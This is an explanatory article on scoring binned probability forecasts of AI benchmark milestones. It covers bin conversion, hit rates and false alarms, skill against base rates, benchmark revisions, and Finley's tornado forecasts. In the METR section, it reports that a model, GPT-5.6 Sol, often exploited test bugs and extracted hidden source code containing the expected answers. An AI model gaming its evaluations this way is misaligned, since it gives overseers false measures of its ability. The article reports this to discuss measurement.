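# Verifying binned probabilistic forecasts of AI capability milestones: hit rates, error margins and skill against base rates

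## Binned milestone forecasts and what it means to verify them

A binned probabilistic forecast divides a question's possible outcomes into non-overlapping ranges, or bins, and assigns each a probability, with the probabilities summing to 100%. Economists and epidemiologists have used such forecasts for years. Respondents to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Survey of Consumer Expectations assign probabilities to preset bins, a format discussed in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (2024). In the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's influenza forecasting contest, one forecast might have 131 bins between 0% and 13%, according to *Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks* (2023).

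A milestone forecast is a probability forecast of whether, when or how far an AI system will reach a stated level of capability, such as a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems).

Verifying a forecast means comparing it with what happened to assess its quality. This definition comes from the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body under the World Meteorological Organization whose online guide covers most of the standard methods. The group likens a forecast to an experiment, which isn't complete until its outcome is known. A single-number forecast is easy to verify. If the forecaster said 23 degrees and the thermometer read 25, the error was 2 degrees. A binned forecast is harder to verify because the forecaster has usually put some probability on whichever bin the outcome falls in.

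### Three forms of milestone forecast

The simplest binned forecast has two bins, yes and no, and a date. A forecaster assigns a probability to one bin, and the other gets the remainder. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, that probability must be between 0.1% and 99.9%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports several examples from a survey of 421 forecasters on whether the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models would rise. The median forecast was 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity and 65% for the same rise in model autonomy. For a rise from medium to high, the medians were 40% in persuasion and 30% in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

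A benchmark score needs more bins, and the bins have an order. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), which is still open, has seven bins for scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. The record was 38.3% in early February 2026. A day after the question opened, the crowd had put 34% on scores from 50% to just under 55%, 45% on 55% to just under 65%, 21% on 65% to just under 75%, and nothing on the other four bins. The modal bin, the one with the highest probability, was therefore 55–65%. But that bin is ten points wide and the one below it is only five, so the crowd gave the lower bin more probability per point of score (6.8% against 4.5%).

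Whoever writes the question chooses the bins, and that choice affects how easy it is to name the right one. Manifold is a prediction market site where traders' bets set the probabilities. Its question *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* has ten equal bins, and a score exactly on an edge goes to the higher bin. The site redrew the bins of an earlier version for *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*, a question about a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, because AI systems had already done better than expected. The new bins are five points wide between 35% and 50%, while the top bin runs from 65% to 100%, so a forecaster who names the top bin has a target seven times as wide.

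The remaining form concerns the year in which something arrives. Manifold's *In which year will a majority of AI researchers concur*, on when most researchers will agree that a superintelligent and fairly general AI exists, has a bin for each year from 2023 to 2040, one for "some year after 2040" and one for never. At one point traders had 32% on "after 2040", by far the most likely bin, although the single years up to 2040 together held about 51%. They had 4% on never. One trader asked how anybody would tell the last two bins apart if 2041 came with no consensus. The complaint is fair, because "never" can't be confirmed on any date. A merged bin, "later or never", avoids this problem because a verifier can settle it when the last named year ends.

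### Turning quantiles into bins

Many published forecasts come as quantiles instead. A quantile is a value below which the outcome falls with a stated probability; the median is the 50% quantile. *The Zoltar forecast archive* (Reich, Cornell and colleagues, 2020), which describes a system for storing forecasts from different fields in one format, ranks ways of expressing a forecast by how much information they carry. A named distribution with its parameters carries the most and converts unambiguously into bins or quantiles. A single best guess carries the least, and nobody can recover probabilities from it.

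The probability of a bin is the probability of falling below its upper edge minus the probability of falling below its lower edge. Sometimes the arithmetic is simple. In Manifold's *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025*, traders put 98.9% on a score above 10%, 93% on above 25%, 55% on above 50%, 18% on above 75% and 6% on above 90%. Subtracting each probability from the one before, starting from 100%, converts these into six bins with probabilities of 1.1%, 5.9%, 38%, 37%, 12% and 6%.

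Binning a forecast of an arrival year takes one more step, because the event may never happen. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI experts who estimated when most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts put 25% on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. Each quarter of this conditional forecast has an unconditional probability of 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. This gives five bins with 20% each: up to 2039; 2040–2050; 2051–2065; 2066–2099; and 2100 or later, or never. The forecast therefore has no modal bin, and reporting only "experts say 2050" leaves out most of it. These figures are medians of separate answers, so possibly no single expert on the panel holds this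 distribution.

A forecast's quantiles usually do not line up with the bin edges. At one point in 2025, the community forecast for Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI on the full Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) had a lower quartile of 50.64%, a median of 64.58% and an upper quartile of 75.14%. If a verifier uses 20-point bins, the edge at 60% lies about two thirds of the way from the lower quartile to the median, so linear interpolation puts 0.25 + 0.67 × 0.25, or about 42%, of the probability below 60%. Linear interpolation is a common choice; *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* uses it between the known points of survey forecasts.

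The method is less reliable in the tails, because the three quartiles don't determine how the lowest 25% of the probability is spread between scores of 0% and 50.64%. A straight line down to zero puts about 10% of the probability in the bin from 0% to 20%. But according to the background to Manifold's question, OpenAI's o1 had already scored 8.81%, and a best score does not fall. Starting the line at 8.81% cuts the bottom bin to about 7% and raises the next one from 10% to 12%. The forecasters never stated any of these bin probabilities. A verifier who scores a converted forecast is therefore partly scoring the conversion, and ought to write down the rule for the tails before looking at the outcome.

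Some forecasts cannot be converted at all. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the 2025 survey's aggregate as the median of the forecasters' individual medians. Epoch AI lists that figure as 88% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering problems. The figure does not show whether the group thought a score of 75% was quite possible or nearly impossible.

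It is also unclear which format a survey should use. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, collected forecasts on 36 questions from 1,147 people, who answered each question both as probabilities for five bins and as five quantiles. Accuracy in the quantile format was the more consistent measure of a person's skill and needed fewer questions to become reliable, but people made more errors in that format and showed more signs of not understanding it.

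### Forecast A, and the several answers to "was it right?"

A small invented example, Forecast A, makes the methods easier to follow. It predicts the best score on an invented benchmark at the end of a year.

| Bin | Best score at year end | Probability | Probability of this bin or a higher one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to under 20 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 to under 40 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 40 to under 60 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
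| 4 | 60 to under 80 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 80 to 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The year ends and the best score falls in bin 4. Was the forecast right?

Judged by its modal bin, the forecast missed by one, since the forecaster favoured bin 3 and the outcome fell in bin 4. But the forecaster had put 25% on bin 4, the second-highest probability and slightly more than the 20% it would get in a uniform forecast over five bins. The forecast looks better still when read as a range, because bins 2 to 4 together held 85% of the probability and include the outcome.

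The last column shows another way to judge the forecast. Five ordered bins contain four yes-or-no forecasts, one for each inner edge: will the score reach 20, 40, 60, 80? The forecaster gave probabilities of 95%, 75%, 35% and 10%, and the score reached every threshold except 80. If a probability above 50% counts as a "yes", the forecaster called three of the four correctly and missed the one at 60. For a reader who cares mainly about 60, that error matters more than the three correct calls.

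None of these readings is a mistake. They answer different questions, and trouble starts when two people use the same word for different ones.

The most confusing term is "hit rate", which has two meanings. Used loosely, it means the proportion correct, or the share of all forecasts that named the right category. In weather forecasting, it means the share of events that occurred which forecasters had said would occur, also known as the probability of detection. The Joint Working Group illustrates both with a made-up year of daily rain forecasts. The forecasters were right on 304 of 365 days, so the proportion correct is 83%. It rained on 105 days and they had forecast rain on 82 of them, so the hit rate is 78%. The two figures are close here, but someone who said "no rain" every day would have been right on 260 days, a proportion correct of 71%, with a hit rate of zero. Forecasters can likewise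 get a high proportion correct on rare milestones by always predicting that they won't happen, so from here on "hit rate" means only the share of events detected.

"Error margin" has three senses, and a report of "70% right, within the margin of error" could refer to any of them. It can mean a tolerance window, the distance from the outcome within which the verifier counts a forecast as right. With a tolerance of one bin, the modal bin of Forecast A becomes a success. It can also mean a stated interval, a range that the forecaster says will contain the outcome with a given probability. The Metaculus quartiles above form a 50% interval, from 50.64% to 75.14%, and outcomes should fall outside such intervals half the time. Finally, it can mean the sampling margin, the uncertainty in a score that comes from having few settled questions. With five questions, a single outcome moves the proportion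 correct by 20 percentage points.

### Accuracy, calibration, skill and value

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good: it can match what the forecaster believes (consistency), match what happened (quality), or benefit the people who use it to make decisions (value). Outsiders can rarely observe consistency, and Brooks and Doswell (1996) declined to comment on it when they restated Murphy's scheme in their study of weather forecasts. Verification assesses quality and, when the users' circumstances are known, value. Quality includes accuracy, calibration and skill.

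Accuracy is how close the forecasts came to the outcomes. One can measure it for Forecast A alone, using the proper scores explained later.

Calibration, which meteorologists call reliability, is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. About a quarter of all the bins to which a forecaster gives 25% should come up. Forecast A alone cannot show whether its forecaster is calibrated, because bin 4 either came up or did not. A later version of the meteorologists' guide, hosted by CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, says that a single probabilistic forecast is difficult to verify and that a set is needed. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* likewise warns that scores on individual questions are not very informative.

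Skill is accuracy relative to a simple reference forecast, a comparison meant to account for some questions being easier than others. A common reference is the base rate, which is how often the event, or each bin, occurs in a comparable set of cases. Weather forecasts can be compared with decades of records. For AI milestones, the comparable set is often short or open to dispute, so verifiers may instead use equal probabilities for all bins, no change, or a continuation of the trend. These references can produce very different forecasts. On the Good Judgment Open question, equal probabilities put 14.3% on each of the seven bins. No change means the score stays at 38.3%, which puts all the probability on the bin below 40%, where the crowd had put none. Beating a no-change forecast is weak evidence of skill when a benchmark score rises every few months.

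A forecaster can be well calibrated without having skill, or have skill without being well calibrated. Someone who always reports the base rate will be well calibrated if that rate holds, but will have no skill over it. Suppose another forecaster gave 40% to every milestone that arrived and 10% to every one that did not. Those probabilities are badly calibrated, since the milestones given 40% always arrived, but anyone who noticed the pattern could use them to predict every outcome correctly.

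A forecast's value depends on who is using it. The Joint Working Group gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. Its opposite example is a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. The model would score poorly on most measures but could still be very useful to a forecaster writing the public bulletin. For Forecast A, suppose that a company needs new security measures in place if the score reaches 60, which the forecaster gave a 35% probability. If the measures cost a tenth of the loss they would prevent, 35% was ample reason to act, even though the modal bin was wrong. If they cost half the loss, the same forecast was a reason to wait, and the company was left unprotected.

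A verifier has to work in a set order, because choices made after seeing the scores can produce almost any verdict. The verifier first decides which score counts as the outcome, on which date and from which source, and which questions belong in the set. The next step is to count hits, misses and false alarms, and then to score the full set of probabilities, because counts don't distinguish a 51% forecast from a 99% one. The verifier then gives any credit for near misses, under a tolerance fixed beforehand, and checks the stated intervals. Comparing the forecasts with a reference forecast makes sense only after these steps, and only a difference from the reference is worth testing for luck. The last step is to decide how much missed milestones and false alarms matter. That depends on the user, so two users can rightly reach opposite conclusions from the same record.

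## Fixing the outcomes and the set of questions

A score compares probabilities with outcomes, so a mistake about an outcome affects every number computed from it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) measured how often such mistakes happen. They had AI agents write 1,499 questions, mostly on politics, law and the economy, and settle them a few months later. An expert forecaster then settled 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors: one false yes, one false no, and two questions that the agents should have voided because the data were unavailable. Questions written by people also have problems, and Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 8% of Metaculus questions are voided.

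Settlement errors distort a forecaster's score most when the forecaster was confident and right. If an event happened but the verifier records that it didn't, someone who gave it 99% loses much more than someone who gave it 60%. News questions are probably easier to settle than questions about AI benchmarks, because the people who run a benchmark choose its conditions and may change them while a question is open.

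### How one milestone gets several outcomes

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations.

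Suppose Forecast A were about this benchmark. With the Standard harness, the outcome would fall in bin 4, which was given a 25% probability, and with the Provider Adapter it would fall in bin 5, which was given 10%. The score also depends on how much reasoning testers allow. Across six reasoning settings in the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so a question about "Astra's score" that doesn't specify the harness and reasoning setting could resolve to any of the five bins.

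A question that asks for the best score settles which reasoning setting to use but not which harness, because ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses on its leaderboard. The Standard harness tests all models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter tests each model with the features its developer designed for it. For a question written when the Standard harness was the only official one, the Standard score of 62.7% is the more defensible outcome. A verifier who relied on headlines would probably have recorded the other score, 99.9%, which OpenAI announced and many outlets compared with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison.

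Sometimes a benchmark changes. Tier 4, the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, had 50 problems until June 2026. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI warned that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, and the final count was 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7, which left 43. Models rank much as they did before, but their scores are higher. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a record of 38% on the old version, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the leader on the new version, Claude Fable 5, at 88%. Both better models and the corrections contributed to that rise, and the two records alone can't show how much each contributed.

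Corrections alone could change which bin an outcome falls in. Suppose a model solves 24 of the 31 sound problems, but the answer key wrongly rejects its solutions to the faulty ones. It scores 24 out of 50, or 48%. After the update, it gets credit for nine of the 12 corrected problems and the seven removed ones no longer count, so it scores 33 out of 43, or 77%. The outcome moves from bin 3 of Forecast A to bin 4, so the modal bin is no longer correct, even though the model is the same.

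Smaller changes can matter when the outcome lies near an edge. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the amount of text that a model may process per problem increased tenfold in November 2025. In January 2026, after any question with a year-end deadline had closed, Epoch AI regraded one Tier 4 problem, reran another and adjusted several scores. The private set had 48 problems, so each was worth about two percentage points. Epoch AI marked three problems as wrong for Gemini 3 Pro because of connection failures. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in one run, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives eight (17%) for two runs combined, so a question with an edge at 15% needs to specify how many runs are allowed.

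METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had to decide what to do about cheating. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated its horizon in three ways:

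| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

A question on whether the horizon would exceed 16 hours resolves "no" under the first row and "yes" under the others. If the criteria specify METR's standard method, the answer is no. But METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so a verifier could reasonably void the question, as long as the voiding rule was set before anyone knew which forecasters would benefit from it.

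SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems, has the opposite problem because its faults lower scores. Epoch AI cited analyses that put the error rate at 5% to 10%, and doubted that flawed problems explained why the best score in 2025 stopped near 80%. OpenAI's February 2026 audit makes that explanation more plausible. The company checked 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those flawed problems make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Some of them can still be solved, since Epoch AI had found that at least one model had solved 87% of the benchmark's problems. Still, a forecaster who expected a best score of 88% may have erred more by overlooking the benchmark's faults than by overestimating the models.

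All of these outcomes are published measurements, and a model can have a capability before anyone publishes a measurement of it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's own harness. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, Gemini 3 Pro's score settled a 2025 forecast, but Epoch AI thought that two untested rivals might have beaten it. Published scores are the practical basis for most questions, but a question can resolve "no" even though the capability exists, so the forecaster is also predicting whether developers will run the test and report the result.

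Results can also be published after the deadline. Epoch AI first reported the 2025 outcome for OSWorld, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. The change doubled the error of the median forecast, which was 60%, from 6.3 points to 12.6. A question therefore needs two dates, one by which the model must have achieved the score and a later one by which the result must be public.

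### Drawing the bins

Bins narrower than a benchmark's noise separate outcomes that can't be reliably distinguished. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro's score on Tier 4 as 19%, plus or minus 6 points. With 48 problems, a five-point bin contains only two or three attainable scores, and regrading one problem can move the outcome into a different bin. Wider bins, perhaps of 15 or 20 points, would suit a test this small better, although they also hide real differences between forecasters.

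An open-ended top bin is useful when values are too high to measure precisely. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, and METR credited the model Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. A verifier can settle that result if the top bin starts at 16 hours, but not if there are further edges at 32 and 64 hours. The drawback is that a forecaster who expected 20 hours and one who expected 2,000 get equal credit.

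Other scales have a ceiling. Each of the seven tasks in RE-Bench has its own maximum score, and Epoch AI calculated that these maximums average 1.82. Some forecasts exceeded that average, and Epoch AI suspects that those forecasters hadn't considered the limit. But the score used to resolve the question covered only five of the seven tasks, so the ceiling could be as low as 1.54 or as high as 2.03, depending on which two are missing. The outcome can't fall in a bin that lies entirely above the ceiling. If the reference forecast gives every bin equal probability, including that one, forecasters who give it no probability look more skilful than they are.

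The bin edges have to be fixed before the outcome is known. Suppose Forecast A's outcome is 62.7. The modal bin is 40 to 60, so the forecast missed. A verifier then moves the inner edges up by five points, to 25, 45, 65 and 85, adds one at 5, and spreads each original bin's probability evenly over its range. The bin from 45 to 65 gets three quarters of the probability in the old bin 3 and one quarter of that in the old bin 4, which gives 0.30 + 0.0625, or about 36%. This is the new modal bin and it contains 62.7, so the miss becomes a hit even though neither the forecast nor the outcome has changed.

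### Questions that are still open

A question like "Will this happen by the end of 2030?" can settle yes on any day, but it can settle no only at the deadline. Counting only the settled questions before then overstates the share that settle yes. The table shows 20 invented questions of this kind, opened at the start of 2026, of which eight eventually settle yes.

| End of year | Settled yes | Settled no | Still open | Share of yes among settled |
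|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 100% |
| 2027 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 100% |
| 2028 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 100% |
| 2029 | 7 | 0 | 13 | 100% |
| 2030 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 40% |

Until the last day of the five years, a forecaster who gave every question 40% looks far too cautious despite being perfectly calibrated, while one who gave every question 90% looks excellent.

The distortion is harder to spot in a mixed set. If we add 20 hypothetical questions with a deadline at the end of 2027 to the first 20, and six of the new ones settle yes and 14 no, a tally on that date has ten yeses among 24 settled questions, or 42%. The eventual share of yeses among all 40 questions is 35%.

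*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in datasets that test AI forecasters on past questions. In its example, a time traveller from 2035 asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no couldn't be settled until 2040. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had settled early in this way. The bias can also favour no. Whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 could be settled before 2026 only by her death. Similarly, milestone questions about whether a record will stand until some date can settle early only if the record is broken.

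The simplest remedy, which Paleka and colleagues recommend, is to keep only questions for which every possible outcome can be checked by the evaluation date. For the mixed set at the end of 2027, that means keeping the 20 questions due by then and dropping all those due in 2030, including the four that have already settled yes. This loses some data, but the early yeses must be left out because there are no early noes to balance them.

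Forecasts by year let a verifier use the open questions as well. Statisticians call these questions censored because the event has not happened yet and its date, if it has one, is unknown. Suppose a forecaster gave 10% to each year from 2026 to 2030 and 50% to "later or never". If the milestone arrived in 2027, the verifier scores the 10% on that year. If the question is still open at the end of 2027, the verifier adds the probabilities for 2028 to 2030 and "later or never", and scores the total of 80%. This merges all bins after 2027 into one, "not yet", so every question in the set has an outcome. In the 20-question example, four milestones have arrived and 16 have not, so the observed share by the end of 2027 is 20%.

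A forecaster who gave only a single probability, 40% by 2030, can't be scored this way without an assumption. If the event has the same chance of happening each year until it happens, 40% over five years implies about 18.5% over two (1 − 0.6^(2/5)), close to the 20% observed. For AI milestones, a constant yearly chance may well be wrong, and the forecaster never agreed to it.

Some questions can't be resolved, such as a forecast about OpenAI's persuasion risk category after OpenAI removed that category. Voided questions should stay on the published list with the reason for voiding them, so that a verifier can't quietly drop awkward ones. For the same reason, the list has to include milestones that weren't reached.

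### Which forecast counts

Forecasters update as news arrives, so the date of a forecast can matter as much as its quality. During the 2025 AI Digest survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI reported that the median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. Comparing early forecasters with late ones would therefore mostly measure whether they had heard about o3.

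In an invented example, a question stays open for a year and settles yes at the end. A forecaster says 30% for the first six months, 60% for the next three and 95% for the last three. This person thought the event unlikely if we use their first forecast, and nearly certain if we use their last. The time-weighted average is 0.5 × 30 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 95, or about 54%.

Scoring only the first forecast is the best test of foresight, but it ignores skill at responding to news. Scoring only the last rewards people for waiting until the answer is almost obvious. Time-averaging rewards both early accuracy and good updating. It usually means scoring the forecast in force on each day and averaging the daily scores. This is fair only if everyone's average covers the same days, because a forecaster who joined in the final month would otherwise skip the earlier months, when the outcome was harder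 to predict.

For milestones that people must prepare for, it is often more useful to take the forecasts in force at fixed times before the deadline, such as 12, six and one months, and report each separately. The verifier should count back from the deadline rather than from the day the event occurred, because nobody knew that day in advance and events that never happened don't have one.

### What the percentage refers to

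A forecast of 23% may be a probability or a prediction that some quantity will equal 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute confused the two in a report on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Because people might still disagree in 2030 about which scenario had come true, it asked about something it could count, the percentage of panellists who would then pick each scenario as the best match.

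The average expert's answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute reported these as the chances of rapid and slow progress. Critics objected that the experts had predicted shares of votes, from which nobody can recover a probability. Suppose one panellist thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her expected share is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 10, or 27.5%. Another panellist is sure that progress won't be rapid, but expects 27.5% of the panel to say it was. Both give the same answer, although their probabilities of rapid progress are 25% and zero.

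The best answer to such a question depends on how the institute scores it. The critics noted that the institute used squared error, under which the first panellist should report her expected share, 27.5%. Under absolute error, she should report the median of her forecast distribution, 10%.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors maintained that the error had no large effect on its results, which is plausible since this was one of 18 questions. But the correction doesn't fix the answers already given, because at least one respondent admitted misreading the question and others may have done the same. In 2030, a verifier should compare the 23% with the share of panellists who actually choose "rapid". If that share is 40%, the forecast was 17 points too low. It would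 make no sense to score the forecast as a 23% probability of a yes-or-no event. In a later round, the institute asked the panel for timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario.

### Checklist before scoring

- Name the benchmark's version, the set of problems, the harness, the reasoning settings and the number of attempts.
- Name the source that settles the question, and say what happens if it publishes two figures, corrects one later or calls its own result unreliable.
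- Say whether the milestone is the capability itself or a published measurement of it.
- Set one date for the achievement and another for its publication.
- Fix the bin edges before the outcome is known. Check them against the benchmark's noise, its ceiling and the range in which measurement works.
- List every question in the set, including those that were voided and those about milestones that didn't arrive.
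- Leave out questions whose deadlines are still ahead, even if they have already settled, or score all of them with "not yet" as a possible outcome.
- Choose the forecast date or the averaging rule, and apply it to every forecaster.
- Read the exact wording that forecasters saw, and confirm that their percentages are probabilities.
- Have a second person settle a sample of the questions independently, and publish the disagreements.

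## Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Once the outcomes are settled, the simplest check is to count how many forecasts were right. Because milestone forecasts are probabilities, the verifier first has to turn each probability into a "yes" or "no", or reduce each set of bins to a single bin.

### From probabilities to categories

For a yes-or-no question, a probability above 50% usually counts as "yes" and anything else as "no". Under this rule, the median forecasts quoted earlier for OpenAI's risk levels become "yes" for cybersecurity and model autonomy, and "no" for the other two categories. Users who would lose a lot from an unexpected milestone may prefer a lower threshold.

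The conversion discards most of the information in a forecast, because 51% and 99% both become "yes". Suppose one forecaster gives 51% to ten of 40 questions and 49% to the other 30, while another gives 99% to the same ten and 1% to the same 30. Their counts and every score in this section will be identical. But if four of the 30 "no" milestones arrive, the second forecaster gave 1% to events that happened 13% of the time, a serious error that can't be detected from the counts.

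Some verifiers set aside forecasts that are neither a clear "yes" nor a clear "no". Zhang and Casey (2000), who compared scores on Australian seasonal forecasts, added a "nonapplicable" class to their table. A verifier of AI forecasts could do the same for probabilities between, say, 45% and 55%, but should report how many forecasts this excludes. Otherwise a forecaster could improve their record by answering 50% to every hard question.

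When a forecast has several bins, the verifier treats the modal bin, the one with the highest probability, as the forecast. This reduces Forecast A to "bin 3" and discards the 25% on bin 4, where the outcome fell. The modal bin can also contradict the threshold rule. In the Manifold forecast for Humanity's Last Exam described earlier, traders put 38% on scores between 25% and 50%, more than on any other bin, but 55% on a score above 50%. A verifier who uses the modal bin will record a forecast below 50%, while one who asks "will it pass 50%?" will record a "yes". Both conversions are legitimate, so the verifier has to choose one before seeing the outcome.

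### The two-by-two table

Every yes-or-no forecast is eventually counted as a hit, a false alarm, a miss or a correct negative. The Milestone Set, an invented example, contains 40 settled questions about AI milestones, and ten of the milestones were reached. With a threshold of 50%, the forecaster said "yes" to ten questions and was right about six of them.

| | Milestone arrived | Milestone did not arrive | Total |
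|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "yes" | a = 6 (hits) | b = 4 (false alarms) | 10 |
| Forecast "no" | c = 4 (misses) | d = 26 (correct negatives) | 30 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The proportion correct is (a + d)/n, where n is the number of questions. Here it is 32/40, or 80%. Answering "no" to every question would have scored 30/40, or 75%, so the forecaster got only two more questions right.

The hit rate, a/(a + c), is 6/10 because the forecaster said "yes" to six of the ten milestones that arrived. The false alarm ratio, b/(a + b), is the share of "yes" forecasts that were wrong, here 4/10. The false alarm rate, b/(b + d), is the share of milestones that did not arrive but were forecast "yes", here 4/30, or 13%. The two names are easy to confuse, and "13% false alarms" and "40% false alarms" may describe the same record. The frequency bias, (a + b)/(a + c), is the number of "yes" forecasts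 divided by the number of milestones that arrived. It is 1 here because there were ten of each. A value above 1 means that the forecaster said "yes" too often.

Before using anyone else's table, a verifier should check whether its rows hold forecasts or observations. The layout above has forecasts in the rows, but Environment Canada's *Information on Contingency Tables* has observations there. Mixing up the two layouts swaps misses with false alarms, which can change some scores a great deal.

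### Finley's tornado forecasts

The problem with the proportion correct became apparent in 1884. From March to May that year, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether conditions would favour tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He usually issued two forecasts a day, each covering eight hours. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) combines the results into one table.

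| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley published the percentage of correct forecasts, which comes to 96.6% overall. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" all 2,803 times would have been right 98.2% of the time.

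Yet Finley did have some ability to predict tornadoes. The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen later showed that a tornado occurred after 28% of the "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of the "no tornado" forecasts, making tornadoes about 33 times as likely after a "tornado" forecast.

Some of the 72 false alarms may also have been tornadoes that nobody reported. Finley had just over 800 reporting stations and considered them too few for the territory. In *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, Stephenson (2000) considers the sparse network the most likely reason Finley forecast nearly twice as many tornadoes as observers recorded. A correct forecast of an AI milestone would likewise count as a false alarm if a developer reached the milestone but never tested for it.

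Stephenson also shows that a forecaster can raise the proportion correct by discarding information. If Finley had tossed a coin after each "tornado" forecast and kept the forecast only on heads, he would have had about 14 hits, 37 false alarms, 37 misses and 2,715 correct negatives. His proportion correct would have risen to 97.4%, but his hit rate would have fallen from 55% to 27%.

Gilbert's first remedy was to leave out the correct negatives, which are numerous and easy to get when the event is rare. His ratio, a/(a + b + c), divides the hits by the number of cases in which a tornado was forecast or occurred. Finley's forecasts scored 28/123, or 0.228. Later meteorologists reinvented this measure twice, as the threat score and as the critical success index.

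Gilbert saw that this ratio tends to be higher for common events, so he also subtracted the hits expected from luck. Someone who made 100 "tornado" forecasts at random over the 2,803 cases would expect (a + b)(a + c)/n hits, or about 1.8. Subtracting these from both the numerator and the denominator lowers Finley's score slightly, to 0.216.

In the same year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different measure of success. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the forecasts and a random forecaster had made the rest, and he used the infallible forecaster's share, *i*, as the score. If the random forecaster says "tornado" a share *r* of the time, the hit rate should be *i* + (1 − *i*)*r*, and the false alarm rate should be (1 − *i*)*r*. Subtracting the second from the first leaves *i*, so the Peirce score is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. For Finley's forecasts,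 it is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

The Heidke score, named after Paul Heidke's paper of 1926, corrects the proportion correct for chance. It starts from the number of correct forecasts, both "yes" and "no", that a random forecaster would get with the same totals:

E = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)]/n

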